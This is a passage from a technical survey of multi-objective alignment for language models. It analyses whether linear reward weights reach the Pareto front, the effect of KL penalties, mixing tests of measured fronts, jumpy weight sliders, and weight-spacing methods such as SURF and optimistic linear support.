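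The theorem also concerns a slightly different front, which consists of the best trade-offs among the penalized objectives $J_i(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In the three-response example with the uniform reference, the optimum at equal weights scores 0.476 on both penalized objectives. The even mixture of A and C has higher average rewards, 0.5 each, but its larger penalty lowers its score to 0.459 on both. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, no weights give average rewards of exactly (0.5, 0.5), because the model always gives B some probability.

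Lu and colleagues had already used the same remedy in a more general form. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, to every reward. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. They prove that each positive weight vector then has a single best value vector, that these value vectors cover the front of the modified problem, and that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the result.

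They tested the idea on four simulated robots, training each method with five random seeds and scoring it on randomly drawn weights. Their algorithm learned faster and reached higher returns than two earlier methods that use weighted sums. On one robot they also varied the strength of the added term. A stronger term made learning faster and steadier, but at the highest setting final performance fell because the policy was optimizing an objective too far from the original rewards.

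### A weight describes a slope

If the front is convex and the user's utility rises with each average reward, her best point lies on the front and some weight vector selects it, even when her utility is a nonlinear function of those averages. She still has to find that vector, and weights that describe how much she cares about each objective can be the wrong ones.

On a smooth front, the weight vector is perpendicular to the front at the point it selects. The weights that select the user's best point therefore depend on the shape of the front as well as on what the user values.

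Take the quarter-circle front $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$ and a user with utility

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \log v_1 + 2 \log v_2.$$

She cares twice as much about a 1% gain in the second reward as about a 1% gain in the first. At her best point the slope of her utility contour matches the slope of the front, which requires

$$\frac{1/v_1}{2/v_2} = \frac{v_1}{v_2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_2^2 = 2v_1^2.$$

Together with the equation of the circle, this gives the point (0.577, 0.816). The direction perpendicular to the circle there is also (0.577, 0.816), and rescaling its components to sum to 1 gives the weights (0.414, 0.586).

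A user who thinks of the second objective as twice as important would probably enter (1/3, 2/3) instead. The weighted sum then selects the point on the circle in the direction (1, 2), which is (0.447, 0.894). She gets more of the second reward than she wanted and less of the first. The loss is fairly small here. By her own utility function, it is equivalent to lowering both rewards at her best point by 2.4%.

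The same user loses far more utility on the straight front from A to C if she enters her preferred proportions as weights. Her best point there is (1/3, 2/3), and only equal weights support it. Entering (1/3, 2/3) instead makes the weighted sum select only C, which gives her no thoroughness and a utility of minus infinity. On this front, her numbers describe the average outcome she wants, but the interface uses them as an exchange rate.

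The KL penalty reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. With the uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, entering weights of (1/3, 2/3) gives the user average rewards of about (0.06, 0.93). She would do best with weights of about (0.46, 0.54), which give (0.32, 0.65). She is unlikely to guess those weights, because they depend on the rewards of the other responses, the reference model and $\beta$.

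### Where the assumptions fail

Panacea's theorem assumes that a model can represent every distribution over responses, which is not literally true of a real language model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens, while a rank-8 adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca has nearly 20 million trainable parameters by Zhong and colleagues' count. A large model may still come close enough to the few distributions that matter.

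A limit on the model can bring back the gap that randomization removed. Suppose the model that writes its answer in two halves cannot take its first half into account when it writes the second. It can still randomize, but if it writes each half in a detailed style with probability $p$, its average rewards are

$$\big(0.6p^2 + 0.4p,\;\; 0.6p^2 - 1.6p + 1\big).$$

These points form this model's Pareto front, which curves below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and passes through (0.35, 0.35) in the middle, so every weighted sum is highest at one of the two ends. Allowing stochastic policies is therefore not enough to ensure that a linear weight vector can reach the preferred trade-off, because the set of average outcomes also has to be convex.

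Gradient training may also stop at a policy that is not optimal for the given weights, because the problem is not concave in the network's parameters. Lu and colleagues add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies. This is harmless with one reward, because some deterministic policy is always optimal, but in their setting almost all Pareto-optimal outcomes require a stochastic policy.

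Some of the randomness disappears after training if the developer uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. If one treats each response as a single choice, greedy decoding of the KL-penalized optimum returns the response with the highest value of

$$R_{\mathbf{w}}(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

With a uniform reference model, the second term is the same for every response, so the user sees only A or C, as when the policy had to be deterministic. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, the user sees B only if the reference model writes it more than about 2.7 times as often as each of A and C.

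Sampling keeps the mixture, but this may not help a user who judges each response on its own. The model with the uniform reference and equal weights beats the two-paragraph answer on both averages, yet about 84% of the time it gives her either the essay or the one-line reply.

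## What measured fronts of language models look like

Real models and training runs do not fully meet the assumptions of the convexity theorems, so a front plotted from trained models need not be convex. Some recent papers state that linear weights miss non-convex parts of the front for language models, while others report convex fronts. A short calculation on average rewards helps in judging both claims.

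### The mixing test

A service that randomly chooses between two trained models for each prompt can reach any point on the straight line between their average rewards, measured on the same prompts, by changing the probability of choosing each model. This requires no further training. If both points come from one steerable model, the service can randomly choose which of the two sets of reward weights to give it. A third model fails the comparison with these mixtures if one of them beats it on every reward by more than the measurement error. With $m$ rewards, the best mixture may need up to $m$ models.

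For example, suppose two models have average scores of (0.80, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.70), and a third has (0.58, 0.46). An even mixture of the first two gets (0.60, 0.50), so the third falls short by 0.02 and 0.04. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.006 for each model's average and, if the errors are independent, about 0.008 for each shortfall. The smaller shortfall is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. These standard errors account only for the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Repeating the training with other random seeds could move all three points.

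A failed test shows that training missed an available outcome. It does not show that the achievable set is non-convex, because a convex set also contains many points below the lines that join its best ones. To establish non-convexity, a researcher would have to show that no single model of the same kind can reach the line, which cannot be inferred from a few training runs that fall short of it.

If developers trained the third model on a weighted sum, training failed to maximize that sum. The mixture beats the third model on every reward, so it has a higher weighted sum for any weights, including those used in training. The mixture's sum is an average of the two outer models' sums, so at least one outer model must also beat the third model at the training weights. In the example, both outer models score 0.55 at equal weights and the third scores 0.52, so either outer model would have been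 a better result if the third was trained with equal weights.

With a KL penalty, even an optimally trained model can score below a mixture of specialists. In the three-response example with a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum at equal weights averages 0.484 on both rewards. An even mixture of two specialists, one trained only on thoroughness and the other only on brevity, averages about 0.50. The mixture scores higher because it moves much farther from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.39 against 0.08 for the optimum.

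A fair test therefore compares penalized scores, or models at similar KL distances. A mixture's KL divergence is never larger than the average of the two models' divergences, so its penalized score is always on or above the straight line between theirs.

A measured front can pass the test even when it is missing achievable trade-offs. If training maximizes every weighted sum exactly, the resulting points pass whatever the shape of the achievable set, because linear weights never select an unsupported point. In the three-response example without randomization, the plot would contain only A and C, with no sign that B was missing.

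### Fronts reported as convex

Rame and colleagues made a comparison close to the mixing test when they introduced rewarded soups in 2023. Their averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, so averaging the parameters worked better than choosing between the same two models at random. But a curve can lie above the line between its ends and still bend inward partway along, so the comparison does not establish the shape of the whole front.

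A front can also bulge outwards and still fall well short of what is achievable. Wang and colleagues plotted fronts for summaries scored on factual consistency and word overlap with a reference. Their own conditional model and a model that takes the weights in its prompt both dominated rewarded soups. If they had tested only rewarded soups, readers might have mistaken its curve for the true front.

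Zhong and colleagues report that Panacea produced convex fronts "in accordance with the theory" in problems with up to ten preference dimensions. This is encouraging for the training method, because poor optimization could easily have produced dents. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the achievable set, because exactly maximizing weighted sums would give a convex-looking front even if the set were not convex. Fronts in ten dimensions are also hard to check thoroughly, since weights in steps of 0.1 give 92,378 settings for ten rewards, compared with 11 for two.

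In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) combine small adapters specialized for particular weight vectors, using a routing layer to pick the ones nearest to the user's weights. They trained the routers with Chebyshev scalarization to handle non-convex regions of the front. But they describe the fronts they obtained in seven two-reward comparisons, covering assistant dialogue, summaries and safety data, as smooth and convex.

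They also treat a set of models trained separately on linear weighted sums as the upper bound that their system approaches, which is an odd choice if linear weights miss important parts of the front. They give non-convexity as a reason for their design, but the fronts they report do not show it.

Li and colleagues give another reason to avoid linear weights. In their comparison, training on weighted sums often drifted towards the ends of the front and became unstable or collapsed, while training with Chebyshev scalarization remained stable and covered the whole front. This could happen even on a convex front if it is nearly straight, because many different trade-offs then have almost the same weighted sum. The result is a practical advantage for Chebyshev scalarization, but it doesn't show that the front has a region linear weights can't reach.

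### Claims of non-convexity

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) words the case against fixed linear weights most strongly. It states that they provably fail to capture non-convex fronts, and that the problem is especially serious when language models learn from their own sampled responses. For the first claim, it cites the surveys by Roijers and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues and gives the usual geometric argument, but it does not measure a non-convex front.

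They argue that no single fixed weighting can find a language model's best trade-offs, because its average rewards depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear and non-convex way. But a non-convex relation between parameters and rewards can still produce a convex set of average rewards. For example, a model that chooses among the three responses A, B and C through a softmax, the standard function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, has average rewards that are non-linear in its parameters. Its achievable averages still fill the inside of the triangle ABC. Non-convexity in the parameters makes the optimum harder to find, but it does not by itself mean that no weights support that optimum.

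In their main experiments, Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems from Math500. They used simple rules to score three objectives: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The clarity rule, for instance, checked for explicit reasoning steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". The baselines used three fixed weight vectors, in the order accuracy, conciseness, clarity: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

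The three settings are called accuracy-focused, balanced and efficiency-focused. The "front" for each setting consists of the checkpoints (saved states of the model) from its training run that no other checkpoint dominates. It shows how training progressed under one setting, but a user moving a slider would want to see how the final models differ across settings.

The published results give averages over each front, which are also the expected results of picking one of its checkpoints at random. They can therefore go straight into the mixing test. These are the fixed-weight baselines for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a mixture added in the last row:

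| Training weights | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.789 | 837 | 0.977 |
| Balanced | 0.798 | 872 | 0.994 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.778 | 676 | 0.985 |
| 60% balanced, 40% efficiency-focused | 0.790 | 794 | 0.990 |

The mixture beats the accuracy-focused setting on all three measures, so that setting lies below the line. But the gap in accuracy is only 0.001, while a single checkpoint with an accuracy near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.018 even if it were tested on all 500 problems in the test set. Lu, Wang and colleagues also found that REINFORCE's convergence speed varied widely between runs, so they ran each configuration three times and reported the fastest. These figures therefore do not establish a gap larger than the error.

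The results suggest that the three settings do not trace out a front. The accuracy-focused weights gave lower accuracy than the balanced ones. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, the efficiency-focused baseline beat the other two on all three measures. If training had found the optimum for each weight vector, no setting could have beaten another on all three measures, apart from small effects of the KL penalty and of testing on new problems.

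Changing the weights during training helped. One of the paper's two methods raises the weight of an objective when its gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve it, is large and agrees with the gradients of the other objectives. With GRPO, this method reached an accuracy of 0.836, an average length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980, compared with 0.830, 861 tokens and 0.960 for the balanced baseline.

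The new method is better on all three, so it also has a higher weighted sum at the balanced weights. Fixed-weight training therefore failed to maximize that sum, which can explain the improvement without a hidden non-convex region. To be evidence of such a region, the new model would have to offer a trade-off that no fixed-weight model offers and lie below the line between two of them.

The other method keeps the user's weights fixed and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a common factor, which grows when a new checkpoint extends the front. This method did better than the fixed baseline on all three measures in some comparisons but not others. A common positive factor cannot change which response has the highest weighted sum, so here too any improvement must have come from changing the course of training.

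*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* separates the two possible causes more clearly. Studying the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, it identifies an optimization gap, in which conflicting gradients make the model behave inconsistently across weights, and a geometric gap, in which linear weights cannot recover non-convex regions of the trade-off. Its experiments indicate that fixing only one gap is not enough in that setting. The paper proposes combining meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to each weight vector, with a non-linear scalarization.

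*One Model, Many Goals* addresses the same two problems in a similar way. It adapts the model to one preference at a time, so that different preferences do not change the parameters at once, and then merges the adapted parameters. Combined with a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarization, this method covered the front more densely and gave better results on preference weights not seen in training.

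Better results from a non-linear scalarization do not prove that there is a geometric gap in average rewards. Suppose the new method finds a model between two neighbours that came from linear weights. If the model lies above the line between them, it has a higher weighted sum than either neighbour under the weight vector perpendicular to that line. Optimizing well with that vector would have found this model or a better one, so the developers either did not try that vector or did not optimize well enough. If the model lies below the line, choosing between the neighbours at random, with suitable probabilities, gives better average rewards.

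A geometric gap can still matter for users who cannot accept a random mixture. This can happen when the service must use a single network that cannot represent the mixture, or when the user judges each response on its own. The warning by Gu and colleagues about concave fronts falls under the second case because it concerns individual stored responses.

### When one objective falls during training

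Lu and Jiang (2026), who had earlier worked on dynamic reward weighting, define interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* as a fall in one objective from its peak while another improves. The fall must exceed both a noise threshold and 15% of the objective's range. They compared nine existing ways of combining objectives, including linear weights and a smooth Chebyshev method, with a tenth method of their own.

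On MATH-500, again with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives, they trained three models of about 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters with each method. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. It occurred in 18 of the 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models and in one of the ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and that run used linear weights.

A region of the front that linear weights cannot reach does not easily explain this pattern. Chebyshev scalarization can select points that linear weights miss, yet its accuracy also fell at least 0.10 below its peak on both Qwen2.5 models. Linear weights no longer caused interference on Qwen3-1.7B-Base when Lu and Jiang replaced REINFORCE with GRPO. The outcome depended heavily on the model and the training algorithm.

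Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base lost some accuracy even when it trained on accuracy alone, falling 0.059 from its peak to 0.535. When it trained on all three objectives with linear weights, accuracy fell 0.141 from its peak to 0.359, so most of that fall came from the other objectives.

To explain how this happens, Lu and Jiang consider one small update that makes responses with a high combined score $s$ more likely. To a first approximation, the average of reward $m$ changes by

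$$\Delta J_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(r_m(x,y),\, s(x,y))\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A reward rises if the responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. If the model in the three-response example writes A, B and C equally often and the weights are (0.7, 0.3), the covariance is 0.069 for thoroughness and −0.064 for brevity, so brevity falls. With equal weights both covariances are 0.002, and both rewards rise slightly at first.

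This describes one step and does not account for all of Lu and Jiang's results. In tests of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang therefore also analyze when training can stall far from the optimum, for example because the model gives the best response very little probability.

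Interference alone does not prove that the weights failed, because a weighted sum can rise while accuracy falls, and the user may have unknowingly asked for that trade-off. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. In its strongest setting on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. At equal weights, these changes lower the weighted sum unless clarity rose enough to make up the difference. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so COVER had partly changed the trade-off the user had asked for.

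### What else changes a plotted front

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show how much a front can change when the model and the rewards stay the same. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely. Their version draws a weight vector, writes it in front of the prompt, samples two responses and labels the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards as better. They tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on helpfulness against harmlessness and on two measures of summary quality. They plotted 11 weight settings for each and made no claim about convexity.

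The measured front depended heavily on the distribution from which the algorithm drew its training weights. When it drew mostly extreme weights, the assistant model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summary task, drawing mostly balanced weights made the results cluster around a single point. The summary front was also narrow after one pass through the data and much wider after further training. These choices don't change which average rewards the model could achieve, so a gap or dent in one such plot may disappear with different training choices.

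The experiments by Lu, Wang and colleagues contain a similar example. For the gradient-based method, they used a decaying learning rate and switched off the usual limit on the size of updates. The accuracy-focused REINFORCE baseline reported alongside that method averaged 1,375 tokens per response, compared with 837 in the earlier experiment with the same weights. Changing the weights within either experiment made a far smaller difference.

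With only a few weight settings, the shape of the front between the measured points is unknown. Three settings allow only one mixing test for two rewards, and a dent narrower than the spacing between points will not show up. A plot that joins the points with straight lines can hide this. Choosing at random between two neighboring settings could achieve the averages on those lines, but there may be no single setting that produces them. In several plots by Lu, Wang and colleagues, clarity reached its ceiling so quickly that the front for accuracy and clarity shrank to one point, leaving no shape to discuss.

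Choosing checkpoints by their measured scores tends to overstate how good they are. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 0.018, the highest measured accuracy will be about 0.034 too high on average. A front of non-dominated checkpoints contains many such overestimates. A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing the checkpoints on one set of prompts and plotting their scores on another.

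Comparisons between methods also depend on how far each model has moved from its reference. Gupta and colleagues gave their methods similar amounts of computation and used the same KL coefficient for the reinforcement learning and DPO variants, but neither choice guarantees equal KL distances. A method that moves farther can push its front outwards on the reward scores without offering a better trade-off at a given KL distance.

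More prompts will not correct a reward model that scores bad text highly. Gupta and colleagues note that models can exploit the rewards they train on, so they also used a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses from each method. Its ratings also favored their method, by margins of 3 to 15 percentage points.

Other studies found failures that are hard to see on a front. Gu and colleagues observed that competing models repeated phrases and gave extremely short replies. In one of Lu and Jiang's summarization experiments, the score for faithfulness to the article rose while the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four.

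## Jumps and dead zones when the weights are swept

Two models can have the same front and still respond very differently to the slider. One might shift the balance between thoroughness and brevity gradually, while the other might barely change over most of the range and then go from one extreme to the other within a few hundredths of a unit. On the second model, some weight selects the trade-off the user wants, but she is unlikely to find it.

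### A slider that acts like a switch

Suppose a model can write only the essay A = (1, 0) or the one-line reply C = (0, 1), and the reference model writes each half the time. With weight $w$ on thoroughness, the formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives the essay the probability

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | $w=0$ | $w=0.4$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.6$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
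| 0.5 | 11.9% | 40.1% | 50% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 1.8% | 50% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With $\beta = 0.05$, about 96% of the change happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the slider's range. If the slider moves in steps of 0.1, eight of its eleven positions give practically the same result as one of the two ends. A user who wants the essay 70% of the time needs a weight of about 0.521.

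The model gives between 10% and 90% essays over a range of weights about $2.2\beta$ wide. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the curve becomes a step, with only one-line replies below 0.5 and only essays above it. A larger $\beta$ makes the slider smoother but narrows the range of mixes it can produce. At $\beta = 0.5$, even the extreme settings leave 12% of the other response. A value near 0.2 would be a fair compromise here, but developers often choose $\beta$ to stop the model from exploiting its reward models, and that value may not give a usable slider.

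The steep part doesn't have to be in the middle either. If the reference model writes the essay 90% of the time, equal weights also produce the essay 90% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ an even split occurs at a weight of about 0.445.

A steep slider also magnifies small errors in the rewards. Suppose the reference is evenly split again, but the reward model scores the essay's thoroughness at 1.05 instead of 1. With equal weights, the policy then produces the essay 62% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.005$.

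### Flat stretches and corners

The step that appears as $\beta$ goes to zero comes from the shape of the front, which is a straight line from A to C. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions, scored (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). If a policy takes the action scored (0.8, 0.2) with probability $p$, its weighted sum is

$$0.8 - 0.6w + 0.6\,p\,(2w-1).$$

The best choice is $p = 0$ when $w < 0.5$ and $p = 1$ when $w > 0.5$. At $w = 0.5$, $p$ drops out of the formula, so every mixture ties.

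Qiu and colleagues therefore want a method to cover the whole front and also to be controllable, meaning that a user can steer to different policies by changing her preference. Linear weights give her almost no such control on this front. This is one reason Qiu and colleagues favour Chebyshev scalarization, which can give each point on the line its own weights.

Corners of the front have the opposite effect and create dead zones, ranges of weights over which nothing changes. If a response scored (0.6, 0.6) is added to the essay and the one-line reply, again without a KL penalty, the one-line reply wins for every weight below 0.4, the new response wins between 0.4 and 0.6, and the essay wins above 0.6. The slider therefore has three dead zones, with jumps at 0.4 and 0.6. A user who wants a mixture of the essay and the (0.6, 0.6) response has to set the weight to exactly 0.6, and even then,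 training may not settle on the right mixture.

The average rewards in a finite problem form a polytope, so a front for two rewards without a penalty is made up entirely of straight segments joined at corners. As the slider moves, the outcome therefore always stays at one corner for a while and then jumps to another. The jumps may be very small if there are many corners.

Averaging over prompts can produce many corners. Suppose that on half of the prompts the essay scores (1, 0) and the reply (0, 0.5), so the model switches to the essay at a weight of 1/3. On the other half, the essay scores (0.5, 0) and the reply (0, 1), so it switches at 2/3. The overall share of essays then rises in two steps. With thousands of prompts that switch at different weights, the average would rise quite smoothly, even though the response to each prompt still changes abruptly. A smooth plot of average scores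 can therefore hide the jump that a user sees when adjusting the weight for a single question.

### How fast the trade-off moves

Jiang and colleagues put a number on this behaviour, the traversal speed, which is the distance the outcome travels along the front per unit change in the weight. For a one-step problem, in which the model chooses a whole response to one prompt, they derive

$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\beta}\; \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[r_1(y) - r_2(y)\big].$$

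Here $\pi_w$ is the optimal policy at weight $w$, and the distance is measured on the penalized objectives (each average reward minus the KL penalty).

The formula follows from the exponential form of the optimum. Let $d = r_1 - r_2$ be the difference between a response's two rewards. A small increase in $w$ raises the probability of responses with a large $d$, and the average of any fixed score changes at a rate equal to the score's covariance with $d$, divided by $\beta$. With the penalty subtracted from each objective, the first rises at the rate $(1-w)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)/\beta$ and the second falls at $w\,\mathrm{Var}(d)/\beta$. The square root in the formula comes from combining these two rates into one speed. It varies only between about 0.71 and 1, so the variance and $\beta$ account for nearly all differences in speed.

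The outcome moves quickly as the weight changes when the penalty is weak and the current policy spreads its probability over responses with very different trade-offs. If the model almost always writes the same kind of response, the variance is small and changing the weight has little effect. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.05$, the speed is 14.1 at equal weights, 1.0 at a weight of 0.4 and about 0.0004 at 0.2. The dead zones near the ends are the weights at which the model already gives one response almost every time.

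Jiang and colleagues also derive a formula for multi-step problems. It depends on the optimal policy at each weight, so a developer would have to solve the problem across the full range of weights before knowing where the outcome changes fastest.

### Spacing weights by distance along the front

SURF, the method of Jiang and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum and changes only which weights to train on. Adding up the speed from 0 to $w$ gives the distance travelled so far, and dividing by the total length gives a fraction:

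$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(t)\,dt}{\int_0^1 v(t)\,dt}.$$

To get $N+1$ evenly spaced points, SURF picks the weights at which this fraction equals $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.05$, the weights for five evenly spaced outcomes are about 0, 0.47, 0.5, 0.53 and 1.

When the speed is unknown, SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights and briefly trains a policy at each one. It then adds up the straight-line distances between neighbouring outcomes and fits a smooth increasing curve through the running totals. SURF blends this new estimate of $\Phi$ with the old one to dampen noise, uses the result to choose new weights, and resumes training each policy. Jiang and colleagues prove for two objectives that the error in the estimate shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. The proof requires,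 among other things, that the speed never falls to zero and that training at each weight is accurate enough.

A developer could use the same curve to relabel the slider by position along the front. A user could then ask for a point 30% of the way along, and the system would look up the corresponding weight. This would remove much of the guesswork, but the user would still have to work out which position gives the trade-off she likes best. The distances also depend on the units developers use to score the two rewards.

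Re-spacing the weights cannot separate the points on a flat stretch without a KL penalty, because they all share one weight. It also cannot reach unsupported points. On two non-convex test fronts, Jiang and colleagues found that 16 evenly spaced linear weights returned only the two end points. Chebyshev scalarization returned 16 different points from 16 weights, and SURF could then even out the distances between them.

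### Optimistic linear support

An older approach, optimistic linear support, uses the results at earlier weights to choose each new one. It aims to find a convex coverage set, which Hayes and colleagues define as a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weight vector. Such a set can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are best for at least one weight vector, because it can include one policy and leave out those that tie with it.

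*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the procedure with the best weighted score that the policies found so far can achieve:

$$V_S(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\mathbf{v} \in S} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}.$$

Each policy contributes a straight line to this function, and the highest line at each weight forms a surface. This surface has kinks at the corner weights, where the highest-scoring policy changes.

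In the example with the extra response at (0.6, 0.6), the algorithm first solves the problem at the two extreme weights and finds the essay and the one-line reply. Their lines cross at $w = 0.5$, where both score 0.5. A policy that scores 1 on both rewards is still consistent with these results, so the possible improvement at $w = 0.5$ is 0.5. Training at that weight finds the new response, which scores 0.6, and creates corner weights at 0.4 and 0.6, where the possible improvement is 0.08. Training at these two weights finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops after five runs with the complete set.

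It also locates the slider's jumps exactly, because they occur at the corner weights. If the essay and the one-line reply were the only options, it would stop after three runs and report a single jump at 0.5. It would not add any mixture of the two, because no mixture has a higher weighted sum than the better of the two at any weight.

The method tries corner weights because the largest possible improvement always lies at one of them, according to a theorem of Roijers that *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates. A finite problem has finitely many corner weights, and *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this to prove that a related algorithm finishes, at worst, after testing all of them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) reports that, on Deep Sea Treasure with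 the convex treasure values, the trained policies formed the complete coverage set at the 13th iteration.

These guarantees assume that training comes close to the optimum at each weight. With deep networks it may not, and *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that there is then no bound on the quality of the result. Engineers still use the method as a search heuristic. For instance, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) trains neural-network policies for an electricity grid at the extreme weights first, then at corner weights ranked by possible improvement.

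With a KL penalty, the front has no flat stretches, so almost every new policy creates further corner weights and the developer has to stop the search at some tolerance. The search can still choose useful weights. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.05$, it would train at 0, 1 and 0.5, and then at about 0.465 and 0.535. The policies trained at those last two weights give the essay 20% and 80% of the time. With five evenly spaced weights, the policies would instead give the essay almost never at 0 and 0.25, half the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.75 and 1.

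### How evenly trained models respond

Jiang and colleagues compared these ways of choosing weights on three reinforcement learning tasks and one language-model task. They divided the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes by the smallest, so a perfectly even set of points scores 1:

| Task | Even weights | Optimistic linear support | Parameter averaging | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 26.85 | 1.04 | 1.45 |
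| Fishing or gathering wood | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.90 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car | 74.96 | 9.47 | 489.94 | 3.75 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 5.89 | not run | 161.20 | 2.93 |

How severe the problem is depends heavily on the task. When the agent chose between fishing and gathering wood, evenly spaced weights already gave fairly evenly spaced outcomes. In Deep Sea Treasure, many of the evenly spaced weights produced almost identical submarine routes, and the resulting points covered less than half the hypervolume that SURF's did. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, results varied too much between runs to support a precise ranking.

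Optimistic linear support gave the least even spacing in Deep Sea Treasure but covered about twice the hypervolume of even weights. This fits its aim of losing as little weighted reward as possible at any weight. Parameter averaging gave the most even spacing there, but its points lay well below the front, and even spacing is useful only if the points are good.

For the summaries, Jiang and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. One reward model scored the quality of a summary and another scored its faithfulness to the post. All runs used $\beta = 0.05$ and started from a model trained at equal weights. The baseline used six weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while SURF kept the two endpoints and adjusted the four weights between them over seven rounds. Both methods used the same number of training passes per weight.

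SURF cut the gap ratio from 5.89 to 2.93, but the standard deviation of the 2.93 figure was 5.35. Jiang and colleagues attribute this large deviation to the evaluation batches of only 64 prompts, where one unusually short gap can inflate the ratio. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, a steadier measure, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, with spreads of 0.12 and 0.17. This supports the claim that SURF evened out the spacing, at least for one small model on prompts from its training data. Scoring the same models on rewards without the KL penalty gave nearly the same figures.

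Evenly spaced weights did far better here than in the two-response example, where the same six weights and $\beta$ would give a gap ratio above 100,000. Part of the difference is probably due to prompts switching at different weights. The short training may also contribute, since all the models started from the same point and may not have reached the optimum for their weights.

Parameter averaging performed worst, with a gap ratio of about 161. The standard deviation of its five gaps was 1.69 times their mean, which implies that one step of the slider covered roughly two thirds or more of the total distance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model and limited training may have caused this, so the result may not apply to larger models such as the one Rame and colleagues used.

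Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, report smoother control with a related technique. They train one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, subtract the second model's parameters from the first's, and do the same for harmlessness. A user then adds multiples of the two differences to a base model. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, they tried every combination of multiples from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5 and found that both scores shifted smoothly in the intended directions. These multiples scale changes in the parameters, so the formula for traversal speed does not apply to them. The grid would also miss a jump narrower than its steps. In a separate sweep, the score peaked at a multiple of about 1, which suggests that increasing the multiple further would make the model worse.

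Whether a sweep is even also depends on how the interface describes preferences. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) described a preference as a direction and trained Mistral-7B on directions between pure helpfulness and an equal balance of helpfulness and brevity. They tested ten evenly spaced directions on 2,000 prompts and plotted the resulting front. If the directions are 5 degrees apart, the corresponding weight on helpfulness falls from 1 to 0.92 in the first step but only from 0.54 to 0.5 in the last. Evenly spaced angles therefore give unevenly spaced weights, and even spacing in either one doesn't guarantee even steps in the responses.

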